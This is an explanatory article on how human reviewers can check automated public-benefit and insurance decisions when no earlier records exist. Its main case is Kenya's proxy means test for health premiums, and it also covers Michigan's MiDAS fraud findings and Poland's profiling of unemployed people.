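# Human oversight of automated public decisions without prior records

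## Decisions made without earlier records

Governments use software to decide who receives a benefit, what a family pays for public health insurance, who gets a state loan, who goes on an identity register and who holds a plot of land. Human oversight means that a person checks these decisions and has the power to change them. The reviewer normally compares the decision with a record on file, such as a payslip or title deed. In many places there is no such record, because people earn cash that no employer reports, grew up where nobody registered births, or farm land that no surveyor has mapped. A reviewer there has to get the facts another way, for instance by visiting homes, surveying a sample of households or asking neighbours.

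The case of Peris Nduta in Kenya shows the difficulty. She has four children and washes other people's clothes in Dandora, a part of Nairobi built around a landfill. When she broke her leg badly in a fall, she had to register at the hospital with the Social Health Authority (SHA), the agency that took over Kenya's public health insurance in October 2024. One of her sons helped her answer its questionnaire. According to The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026), SHA set her contribution at KSh 650 a month and asked for the full year's KSh 7,800 at once. Her friends raised less than half of that. The hospital sent her home and operated a week later.

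Households without a salary owe SHA 2.75% of their income, with a minimum of KSh 300 a month. A charge of KSh 650 therefore implies a household income of about KSh 23,600 a month. Nobody had recorded that income, and SHA predicted it with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's income from visible traits such as roof material, family size and assets.

If Nduta objects, a reviewer can check that her son typed the right answers and that 2.75% of the predicted income is KSh 650. Neither check establishes whether the family has KSh 23,600 a month, which is what she disputes, and there is no payslip or tax return to settle it. Her position is normal in Kenya, where 83% of workers are in the informal economy. According to SHA figures for March 2026, reproduced in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), 12.6 million of SHA's 16.8 million principal members are in the informal sector.

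### Four kinds of missing record

The decision in Nduta's case depended on her weekly income, which nobody had recorded. A reviewer who wants that figure has to measure it, and by then the weeks in question have passed.

A different problem arises when a government builds its first identity register. Suppose a woman gives her name, her age and a village where nobody kept birth records. Officials can compare her fingerprints with those already on the register to find out whether she has enrolled twice. But they have no older register to check her name or age against, and no list of people who should have enrolled but didn't.

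Credit records have a different kind of gap, because the decision determines whether the outcome can be observed. If a public lender refuses a farmer, nobody learns whether the farmer would have repaid. The lender records repayments and defaults only for the people it accepted, so it cannot identify its wrong refusals from those records. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Finally, records may exist but be wrong or belong to someone else, and a reviewer may trust them anyway. In 2022, Serbia launched a Social Card registry that combines official data on people who receive social assistance. Frota (2026), in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, puts the number of people it excluded at 22,000 to 27,000, often because of outdated or misclassified entries, such as cars sold for scrap long ago or a funeral donation counted as income. In India,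 matching software marked slum dwellers as car owners and several thousand living people as dead, according to an investigation quoted by Gilman (2026) in *Code and Consequences*.

A system can have more than one of these gaps. SHA has no record of informal incomes, and it told journalists that it tries to fill in some of the questionnaire from other government databases, which brings in any errors they contain.

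### Michigan, where reviewers had files

In the US state of Michigan, by contrast, the Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million system called MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. It demanded up to four times the original benefit. A later review found 93% of the accusations wrong, though people often repeat that figure without saying how many cases it is based on.

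The Associated Press (2017) reported that reviewers had looked at 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, upholding 1,462 and overturning 20,965. The 93% thus covers well under half of the cases, all decided by the computer with no human involved. The agency then reviewed the rest of the cases that nobody had appealed and published the totals in August 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed 85% of 40,195 computer-only findings and, even where an investigator had been involved, 44% of 22,589 findings, or about 70% overall. The investigators' cases may have differed from the others, so the gap between 85% and 44% is not a clean measure of what a human adds.

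Sources disagree about who did the reviewing. A federal court opinion that Gilman quotes attributes the 93% reversal rate to the state's Auditor General, while her own text attributes it to the agency. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) supports her, as officials describe their own staff working through the files. The Auditor General had published a separate finding that judges affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed. The resulting 92% failure rate on appeal is easy to confuse with the 93% reversal rate on review.

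A "wrong" finding here means a false finding of fraud, so the 93% rate does not show that 93% of the accused had claimed correctly. The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, though it had an interest in describing them that way.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals from the batch with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had erred by spreading the wages in employers' quarterly reports evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned $500 every week, so her truthful claims for the idle weeks would look like lies. In another 7.5%, a document clearing the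 claimant was already on file but had arrived after the decision, and in 5% there had been no overpayment at all. Only 15% of the reversals resulted from new information that claimants gave the reviewers.

So the reversals depended mostly on the files, even though the files often did not show whether the person had worked in the disputed week. In the wage-averaging cases, reviewers reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and employers often did not. Without one, the agency could not prove its accusation, and that was enough to reverse the finding. Nduta's reviewer has no such default. If the reviewer rejects the predicted income, another figure has to replace it, and nobody has one.

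### Fixed rules and predictive scores

The averaging in Michigan was a fixed rule that always produced the same answer from the same wage report. Once the US Department of Labor had disallowed it, reviewers could look for every case where it had been applied. Frota separates such rules, which apply a set formula and predict nothing, from predictive scores, which estimate an unknown quantity from historical data. He puts machine-learning models in a separate class because their logic is in learned weights that a human cannot read as a formula. SHA's tool, which journalists have called artificial intelligence, is a linear regression. It gives each answer on the form a weight and adds up the weighted answers to produce an estimate, so it is a predictive score in Frota's scheme.

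The difference affects what a recalculation can prove. Portugal lets citizens calculate their entitlements in advance on an official website, using the same legal formula as the administration, so anyone who gets a different result has found a mistake. In Nduta's charge, only the multiplication by 2.75% can be checked this way. The income being multiplied is a prediction, which SHA can calculate without error and still be far from the family's actual income.

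### Ground truth and the two errors

The ground truth of a decision is the fact it depends on. For SHA's formula, this is strictly speaking a household's consumption, meaning the value of everything it uses, because people tend to report what they spend more accurately than what they earn. Where no earlier record of the ground truth exists, someone can measure it separately to test the decisions. This is called a reference measurement.

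Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigated SHA with Kenyan and British partners, borrowed a reference measurement. Kenya's statistics bureau had surveyed 17,000 households in 2021 and estimated each one's consumption from detailed questions. The survey included an elderly farmer in Murang'a County and his wife, who sometimes skip meals for lack of food. The journalists rebuilt SHA's formula and found that it would set the couple's premium at more than 2.5 times the right amount, partly because they own a radio and have a covered toilet. The journalists could identify this error only because an interviewer had questioned the couple, which no one has done for Nduta. The survey figure is itself an estimate based on what households told interviewers, so it brings a reviewer closer to the truth but doesn't establish it.

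Such a measurement can be used to identify exclusion errors, in which the system refuses or removes a person who qualifies, and inclusion errors, in which it accepts a person who does not. In Kenya the "benefit" is the low premium meant for poor households, so SHA makes an exclusion error when it charges a poor family as if it were better off. The table uses invented numbers for 100 households, 40 of which qualify.

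| | Accepted | Refused | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies | 24 | 16 (exclusion errors) | 40 | 16 of the 40 that qualify: 40% |
| Does not qualify | 12 (inclusion errors) | 48 | 60 | 12 of the 60 that do not qualify: 20% |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 | |

The 40% exclusion error rate in this example is close to the actual rate of 39% that Lighthouse Reports found among the poorest two-fifths of Kenyan households. Inclusion error rates need more care because writers use different denominators. The 12 households wrongly accepted are 20% of the 60 that do not qualify and 33% of the 36 that the system accepted. Both figures are correct, so an official can report the smaller one to make the programme look better run.

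An agency without a reference measurement knows only how many cases it put in each category. In May 2026, SHA defended its means-testing tool by saying that it had assessed 92% of informal households at KSh 850 a month or less (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). That figure would be equally true if SHA had put every household in the wrong price band.

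Designers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Economists writing for the IMF (2017) found that in most of the African countries they studied, a proxy means test could at least halve the inclusion error rate but would exclude many poor households. Kenya faced the same choice. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told The Elephant that the government preferred to assess richer households correctly and accept that more poor ones would pay too much.

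Error rates also go out of date. Drift is a change over time in either a system's input data (input drift) or how those data relate to the ground truth (relationship drift). Just before SHA's launch, its consultants, IDinsight, warned that the 2021 survey no longer matched Kenyans' circumstances after several economic shocks. For example, a family may still own the radio it had in 2021 even though it has since lost its income.

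### Who reviews, and what they see

The case officer is closest to the household. In Nairobi that is someone like Grace, a community health promoter who visits people at home, helps them fill in the form and sees the number it produces. She can see that a family is struggling to eat, but not how the formula weighed its answers. Frota warns that a caseworker may be formally "in the loop" and still lack the authority, time or information to challenge a result, and notes that Serbia's registry reduced social workers' freedom to check circumstances through field visits. Officers who review a colleague's decision may not understand the calculation much better. In Australia's benefits agency, according to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), the calculation print-outs are so hard to read that internal reviewers often concentrate on basic matters, such as whether the claimant lives with a partner.

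An appeal body has more information, because claimants bring facts to a hearing that the agency never had. But it hears only from people who appeal. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the Michigan fraud cases, about 7%, while 62,784 were never appealed. Many of the accused did not learn of the finding until the 30-day window for appeals had closed. Australian tribunals corrected only 0.05% of the errors in "robodebt", an unlawful scheme that billed welfare recipients for supposed overpayments. People also have little reason to appeal errors in their favour. Khaoya expected overcharged Kenyans to appeal and get the mistake fixed, but said a rich household with a low premium "will never own up".

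A state auditor can examine the controls and totals of a whole system. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that Michigan's Auditor General examined access to the MiDAS servers, the backlog of appeals (more than 26,000 cases at its peak in April 2015) and how those appeals ended. The audit found that judges affirmed only 8% of the fraud accusations appealed to them. This was a strong warning, but people who appeal are not a random sample of the accused, so the state could not determine from this figure how many of the others were innocent.

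Outside investigators start with the least information. For Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), reporters asked SHA for its formula in August 2025 and got an answer in November, after Kenya's Ombudsman had ordered one. SHA disclosed the formula and the list of variables but withheld the weights. The reporters and their partners at Lighthouse Reports estimated the weights from the 2021 survey, so their version may differ from the one SHA runs. They also tested it on answers collected by trained interviewers, whereas SHA relies largely on self-reported answers. They did have measured consumption for thousands of households, which an officer, a tribunal or an auditor normally lacks. This allowed them to estimate how often the formula misjudges poor families, but Nduta was not in the survey, and what she earned is still unknown.

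## What a reviewer can catch in a single case

Kenya's 2019 data protection law prohibits, by default, important decisions that a machine makes alone. It is one of 41 policy documents from around the world that Green (2022) collected in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, all of which call for some kind of human role. This is usually case review, in which an official looks at a single decision and may change it. For someone like Nduta, the value of such a review depends on what the official sees, how long they have, what they must do to disagree with the computer and who answers for the result. Wagner et al. (2025) raise much the same questions about any system with a human in the loop.

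### A review in a Polish job centre

Researchers have closely documented one such review in Poland, where job centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. People in profile III, about a third of the total, lost access to nearly all the regular programmes. The job centres had records of age, education and work history, but not of how far someone would commute or whether they would move for a job.

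Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the procedure in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The software used 24 questions and answered eight of them from data the office already held. A counsellor answered the other 16 during an interview, choosing from fixed lists that the ministry advised counsellors to hide from the unemployed person. The question about what made it hard to find work had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor said that for a homeless client she ticked "too much competition" if the only problem was the missing address, and poor self-presentation if the problem was hygiene.

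The average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after in 2014.

The software then proposed a profile, which the counsellor could accept without comment. To change it, the counsellor had to type a justification, while a highlighted message reminded them that the system recorded all changes, which the ministry could inspect later. Unemployed people had no right of appeal, and some did not know they had a profile. A counsellor who disagreed with the software might therefore have to answer to the ministry, but nothing in the procedure held anyone responsible for accepting a bad profile.

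### When the reviewer has only the form

More time would not have helped a counsellor who had only the software's information. Suppose that 1,000 families give identical answers to a benefit questionnaire about the roof, the radio and the number of children, and the software refuses them all, although 100 of them qualify. An officer who reviews the refusals using only those answers cannot tell the 100 families from the other 900. If the officer overrules 200 refusals, about 20 will be wrong refusals and about 180 will be correct ones, which is 20% of each group.

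The software made 100 errors, all exclusion errors. After the review there are 260 errors, of which 80 are exclusion errors and 180 are inclusion errors. In general, if a share *p* of the decisions is wrong and the officer overrules a share *q* without being able to tell right decisions from wrong ones, the share of wrong decisions afterwards is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, which equals *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). As long as the software is right more than half the time, each extra overruling adds errors on average. An agency might still accept the extra errors if it considered a wrong refusal more than nine times as bad as a wrong payment, but then it should approve all 1,000 families instead of letting an officer pick 200 arbitrarily.

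Now suppose the officer visits every home and looks for a sign of hardship that the questionnaire does not cover, such as a lack of stored food. The officer finds it in 80 of the 100 families that qualify and in 45 of the 900 that do not, and overrules the refusal in those 125 cases.

| What the officer does | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
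| Overrules nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrules 200, using the form alone | 20 | 180 | 260 |
| Overrules 125, after home visits | 80 | 45 | 65 |

The visits help because empty food stores are 16 times as common among families that qualify (80%) as among those that do not (5%). There are nine correct refusals for every wrong one, so this sign has to be more than nine times as common among qualifying families for the visits to reduce the total number of errors. If the officer had found empty food stores in 10% of the families that do not qualify, the visits would have corrected 80 wrong refusals and overturned 90 correct ones.

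Other facts can nearly settle a case on their own. Suppose record-matching software links a poor family to a car and the agency refuses the family because of it. An officer whose screen shows only that the family owns a car has no grounds to disagree, and officers in the Indian state of Telangana tended to defer to the software in such cases. With the car's registration number, the officer can look up the registered owner and compare the name and address with the family's. No such number exists for Nduta's weekly earnings, so her reviewer would have to use weaker signs, like the food store.

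This limit applies only to cases with identical inputs. A reviewer who has only the form can still catch a mistyped answer or a rule the agency misapplied, as Michigan's reviewers did with the averaged wages. An experienced officer may also notice that the formula treats a whole group badly, such as elderly farmers who own old radios. The officer could then correct that group's decisions, but still could not tell which of two farmers with the same answers was the poor one.

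### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that policymakers who require human oversight assume people can provide it, but that people often cannot, and that the requirement then makes faulty systems look safe.

The assumption takes different forms in the 41 documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the official's discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green found that the documents rarely cite evidence that human review works. Where they do discuss evidence, the main concern is that people rely too much on the computer. He also points out that an agency could comply with the letter of a "solely" rule through any nominal human involvement, such as having a clerk click "accept". Courts have relied on human review too, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the ruling on Aadhaar, India's biometric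 identity system, as an example.

Green argues that people often fail at overseeing automated decisions, citing research on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough independent checking. Police in London thought that matches from a face recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overruled risk scores, but often to detain defendants the tool had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The usual remedies have also fallen short. In some studies, explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

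In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's two best candidate answers. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over the baseline on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly. On the 76 it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell the difference.

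Expertise helps a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and lay people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more wrong decisions than a control group that saw none. The tutors followed wrong suggestions less often than the lay people did when the AI showed only a label or highlighted parts of the text. When it gave only written reasoning, the tutors and lay people did not differ significantly.

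None of these participants was deciding a real benefits claim. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) found little research on what oversight should look like in practice and no concrete answers about which techniques suit benefits agencies. They still write that human oversight improves outcomes and cite Green's article as support, although he argues close to the opposite.

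Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise faulty systems rests on a handful of cases. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing because they were free to depart from it. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and brings back the court's original worry if it does. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, and the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief and the companies had put the system into use, and the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

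These cases show that people in charge use human review as a defence, but not that an agency would have given up its software if nobody had required a reviewer. It might have run the same software without one, which could have been worse. This part of the argument is therefore weaker than the evidence about reviewers' mistakes.

The best reply to Green is that officers who have information the computer lacks do catch its errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible child neglect see a risk score for each case, and an evaluation found that they overrode many mistaken scores. Green mentions this only briefly, against other evidence that algorithmic errors mislead experts. But call screeners also have the caller's account, which may explain why they did better. If so, the result fits the example of the 1,000 families, where the same officer does harm when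 working from the form alone but good after a visit. Green's objection would then apply most strongly to desk review, and less to someone like Grace, the health promoter in Nairobi who visits families at home, provided she has the authority to act on what she sees.

### Why Polish counsellors rarely disagreed

Polish counsellors also met people face to face and could change the result, but according to ministry figures from 2015, they did so in only 0.58% of cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts corrections at below 4%. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how and were occasionally willing to do it.

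Automation bias is one possible explanation for why reviewers defer to software, but *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which drew on interviews, documents and official statistics, found that counsellors were reluctant to overrule the software even though they were critical of it. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later mixed-methods study of the same system, argued that earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which caseworkers work. It identified four groups of factors that shape oversight, relating to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

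The Polish evidence suggests how each of these factors can matter. The ministry's policy was ambiguous because it gave counsellors the power to make the final decision but monitored those who used that power. The organisation of the job centres left counsellors with large caseloads and interviews of a few minutes, often in shared offices without privacy. Counsellors also had different ideas of their professional role. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that many treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used the profile as part of a broader diagnosis or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. The software required a justification only from counsellors who disagreed with it.

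Some counsellors disagreed less openly, by choosing answers that would produce the profile they had in mind. The software then recorded that the counsellor had accepted the profile, so the official figures understate how often staff disagreed with the software. This practice did not always help the unemployed person. Counsellors described one strategy of making sure that a homeless client ended up in profile III, with almost no help available, whatever the software calculated.

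### How to read an overrule rate

Even without these workarounds, an agency could not tell from a rate of 0.58% alone whether it had accurate software or counsellors who missed most of its mistakes. The rate would be about 0.58% if the software put 0.6% of people in the wrong profile and counsellors caught nearly all of them. It would be about the same if the software were wrong about 40% of people and counsellors caught one mistake in 70.

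Poland had no measurement that could have shown the profiles to be accurate. The law required help that suited each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. It had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. The low overrule rate is therefore weak evidence of whether people got suitable help.

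*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies monitor how often and how fast officials approve recommendations. It treats never overruling the system, or overruling it seemingly at random, as evidence that oversight is not meaningful. Speed is the more useful sign, because an official who spends 15 seconds on a question cannot be checking much, however good the software is. Never overruling is ambiguous because it can sometimes be the right choice. The officer with 1,000 identical forms made the fewest errors by leaving every refusal alone, so pressure to overrule more often would have done harm.

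A high override rate can also mislead a manager, who might take it as a sign of alert reviewers. In a preregistered experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right in 75% of trials, and they overruled it in 30.5% of trials. They overruled correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. If they had accepted all the advice, they would have been right 75% of the time, but with their changes they were right at most 64% of the time.

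Changing how the AI presented its advice did not solve the problem. Participants trusted both correct and wrong advice more with one interface than with another. They kept 77.4% of the correct advice, compared with 67.8%, but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%.

An agency can learn more by asking officers to record their own decision before they see the software's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures reliance this way, by considering only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's and checking how often the person then switched. This separates officers who already agreed with the software from those who changed their answer to match it. Green also cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm after committing to a preliminary answer. But an officer who switches may be right to do so, and the experimenters could tell good switches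 from bad ones only because they knew the correct answers. A benefits agency doesn't have correct figures for household incomes, and can get them only by measuring some households' incomes itself.

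## Testing a poverty score against a household survey

No agency can measure what every family lives on, but a statistics office can measure this for a sample of families, as Kenya's did in its 2021 household survey. SHA's designers built their proxy means test from that survey, and journalists later used the same survey to find out how often the test is wrong.

Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, and a colleague proposed proxy means tests in the mid-1990s for countries where few households had income or tax records. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries now use them to choose who gets cash transfers and other support, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

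### From a survey to a premium

Interviewers ask each household in the sample what it eats, buys and uses, and statisticians add up the answers to get its consumption per person. The interviewers also record simple traits, such as the type of roof, the type of toilet and the number of children. A regression then finds the weights on those traits that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and measured consumption. For households outside the sample, the agency asks only about the traits and applies the weights.

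Kenya's formula has this form:

log *c* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₃*x*₄₃ + *e*

Here *c* is monthly consumption per person, the *x*'s are a household's values on 43 variables and the *b*'s are the weights. The logarithm keeps a few very rich households from dominating the result. The last term, *e*, is the part of consumption that the answers do not account for. Statisticians can calculate it for every household in the survey but not for a family like Nduta's, so the formula treats it as zero.

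SHA has not disclosed its weights, so those below are invented. The household being scored is a rural family of four with a radio and a covered toilet but no electricity.

| Item | Answer | Adds to log *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 8.70 |
| Household size | 4 people, at −0.12 each | −0.48 |
| Radio | yes | 0.10 |
| Covered toilet | yes | 0.15 |
| Electricity | no | 0 |
| Total | | 8.47 |

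Undoing the logarithm (*e* to the power 8.47, where *e* is now the constant 2.718) gives about KSh 4,770 per person, or KSh 19,080 for the family. At 2.75%, the premium is KSh 525 a month. Without the radio and the toilet, it would be KSh 409. Because the formula works in logarithms, each trait changes the prediction by a percentage. The radio adds about 10.5%, regardless of when or how the family got it.

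### Rebuilding the Kenyan formula

SHA uses one set of weights for urban households and another for rural ones. Lighthouse Reports and Africa Uncensored reconstructed both sets using 80% of the surveyed households, then used them to predict the consumption of the other 20%. Testing on separate households matters because a regression partly fits the peculiarities of the households used to estimate it, so it looks more accurate on them than it will be on others. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the reconstruction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

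The urban formula had an R-squared of 0.66 and the rural one 0.46. R-squared is the share of the variation in log consumption that the predictions account for, so the rural formula's combination of the 43 variables left more than half of the variation among rural households unexplained. Both values are similar to those of proxy means tests in other countries.

The errors were largest at the extremes. The formula overpredicted consumption for 80% of the poorest households and got 16% right, while it underpredicted consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest. The exclusion error rate rose from 39% for the poorest 40% of households to more than 50% for the poorest 25%. Part of that increase is expected because a smaller group is harder to target. Choosing 40% of households at random would miss 60% of the poorest 40%, and choosing 25% at random would miss 75% of the poorest 25%. The formula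 does better than chance in both cases but still excludes a large share of the people the low premium is meant for.

The formula is most likely to miss poor families that don't look poor. Households with electricity are less often poor, so the formula predicts higher consumption for them, and a poor household with electricity is more likely to be wrongly placed above the line. The same happens to poor households whose head finished secondary school and to those in richer counties. The survey included a young farmhand in Meru County who lives alone, usually walks four kilometres to work and eats less than she would like. The formula estimated her income at nearly twice the actual figure, partly because she has electricity, wooden walls and a high school education.

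Overpredicting a household's income does not always lead to an overcharge, because households pay the same KSh 300 minimum on any income up to about KSh 10,900 a month. A family living on KSh 7,000 pays nothing extra if the formula estimates its income at KSh 10,000. The share of the poorest that SHA overcharges is therefore probably somewhat below 80%.

The error rates would differ if SHA cleans the answers, fills in missing ones or adjusts the final predictions in ways it did not disclose. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the same interviewers surveyed the held-out households and the households used to set the weights, in the same year. But families who fill in SHA's form themselves may leave out the radio, which would lower their premiums and offset some of the overcharging.

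It is also unclear what a correct premium would be. Kenya's Social Health Insurance Act (2023) defines means testing as a way to determine whether a household has the ability to pay, but the rules charge a percentage of income and the formula predicts consumption. Income and consumption can differ a great deal for a farming family that eats its own maize and has little cash, or for one that is selling its goats to buy food. The audit would count a premium as correct if it matched the family's consumption, even if the family could not pay it.

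*Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025), a paper by two Kenyan researchers, reported lower error rates for a proxy means test for Kenyan health insurance. Focusing on the poorest 40%, it reported an exclusion error of 25.9% and an inclusion error of 28.7%. Khaoya is the economist who worked on SHA's early design. Lighthouse Reports says its own R-squared values are comparable to those in a working paper on the same survey by someone involved in SHA's design, apparently this one. Two formulas with the same R-squared can have different exclusion errors if their designers set the cutoff for "poor" in different places, which may explain much of the gap between 25.9% and 39%. Ng'ang'a and Khaoya withdrew the paper in May 2026, the month the investigation came out, so its figures are weak evidence against the audit.

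### Why a regression overpredicts the poorest

Suppose eight households fall into two types. Four have mud walls and no radio, and consume KSh 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 6,000 per person. The other four have brick walls and a radio, and consume KSh 3,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 14,000. A regression that sees only the walls and the radio predicts the average of each type, which is KSh 4,000 for the first and KSh 8,000 for the second. (Logarithms would change the numbers but not the pattern.)

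These predictions are right on average, but they are too high for the three poorest households, which consume KSh 2,000, 3,000 and 3,000 and get predictions of KSh 4,000, 4,000 and 8,000. This happens because a household can only be among the very poorest if it consumes less than most others with the same answers. The predictions for the two richest households are too low for the same reason. Households with identical answers get the same prediction whatever weights the score uses.

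The size of the effect depends on R-squared. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, a household whose log consumption is *d* below the average has a predicted log consumption that is, on average, only *R*² × *d* below it. The rural R-squared is 0.46, so a rural household with half the typical consumption is predicted, on average, to have 0.5 to the power 0.46, or 73%, of the typical level. That is 45% above its actual consumption. The table gives the average prediction at other consumption levels, using the two Kenyan R-squared values.

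| Actual consumption, relative to typical | Rural prediction (*R*² = 0.46) | Urban prediction (*R*² = 0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 53% of typical (111% too high) | 40% of typical (60% too high) |
| One half | 73% of typical (45% too high) | 63% of typical (27% too high) |
| Double | 138% of typical (31% too low) | 158% of typical (21% too low) |

The finding that the formula overpredicts consumption for 80% of the poorest is thus about what one should expect. If log consumption follows a bell curve, a regression with these R-squared values would overpredict consumption for roughly 84% (urban) to 94% (rural) of households at the average level of the poorest fifth. The Kenyan designers could have got this result without making a mistake or intending any harm. According to Khaoya, though, the government knowingly accepted it.

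A designer could stretch the predictions away from the average until they are as spread out as actual consumption. That would lower the charges of many poor families, but it would increase the rural formula's average squared error by about 19%, because it would also enlarge the errors for everyone whose answers are misleading. Only more informative questions would reduce the errors at both ends.

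### Error in the survey itself

The survey's consumption figures also contain errors. If interviewers ask about the past week's food, they will interview some families after an unusually lean week. Those families will be over-represented among the households recorded as poorest, and a prediction that looks too high for them may be closer to their normal consumption than the survey figure is.

Survey error explains more of the overprediction when the survey is less accurate. If *λ* is the share of the measured variation that is real, and the errors are random and unrelated to the traits in the formula, survey error accounts for (1 − *λ*)/(1 − *R*²) of the average gap, measured in logarithms. If *λ* is 0.9, survey error explains 19% of the gap in rural Kenya and 29% in urban Kenya. If *λ* is 0.8, the shares rise to 37% and 59%.

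With *λ* at 0.8, rural households that the survey puts at half the typical consumption actually consume 57% of the typical level on average, and the formula predicts 73%. The overprediction falls considerably, from 45% to 27%, but these households are still overcharged.

A statistics office can estimate *λ* by interviewing some households twice in the same season and comparing the two results. This works only for random errors. If families with a shop regularly hide part of their spending from interviewers, both interviews will miss it. The regression will give shop ownership too low a weight, and the test on held-out households will not reveal the problem because their figures have the same bias.

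### IDinsight's warning and its proposed fix

SHA learned of the problem before the launch, when its consultants, IDinsight, reported that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and "highly likely to miscalculate" what they should pay. According to The Elephant, IDinsight criticised not only the survey's age but also its coverage, which included too many middle-income households and very few from pockets of poverty. The journalists' test has the same weakness because its held-out households come from the same survey, so it provides little evidence about the places where the formula may perform worst.

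With no new national data available, IDinsight carried out its own survey and proposed a different procedure. A first model would sort households into low, middle and high income, and a second would place each one in a narrower income band. Fixed rules would override the models in some cases. For example, any household whose head was retired, a housewife or not working would go into the KSh 5,000 to KSh 10,000 band, where everyone pays the minimum. IDinsight estimated that its changes would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. It did not guarantee an overall improvement, and said it could not give accuracy figures without current, nationally representative data.

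The journalists also rebuilt IDinsight's version and tested it on households from the 2021 survey. It put 47% of households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the original formula. It would also have overcharged a larger share of low-income households, charging some KSh 800 or more instead of KSh 300. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, who carried out the investigation for Africa Uncensored, concluded that the poorest paid too much with or without the changes.

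This trial may have been unfair to IDinsight, because the consultants were trying to correct for economic shocks since the survey. A correction that fits Kenya in 2024 could well match consumption measured in 2021 less closely. The trial is good evidence that the new procedure was no better at reproducing the old survey, but only a survey from 2024 or later could show whether it would have charged people more accurately. In any case, SHA told the journalists in November 2025 that it was still using the original formula.

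### The authority's defence

SHA mainly argues that the old system was worse. Informal workers who joined the previous insurer paid a flat KSh 500 a month. That was up to 5% of their income, while some high earners paid as little as 0.17%, according to an SHA statement reported in Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. SHA also pointed out that Colombia and Indonesia use proxy means tests, that the government pays the full premium for households it identifies as indigent, and that members can pay in instalments or ask for a review.

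The comparison with the flat rate is fair. A household with an income of KSh 10,000 paid 5% before and would pay 3% under the new minimum if SHA estimates its income correctly. It would pay more than before if SHA put its income above KSh 18,200, where 2.75% equals the old flat rate of KSh 500.

According to SHA figures reported by Nyambura, 45% of informal households fall in the KSh 300 to KSh 500 band, 47% fall in the KSh 501 to KSh 850 band, and 7.5% pay over KSh 1,000. More than half are therefore assessed at more than the old flat rate. Many of them may be able to afford it, which would make the new system fairer, as SHA says, but only measuring their consumption could establish that.

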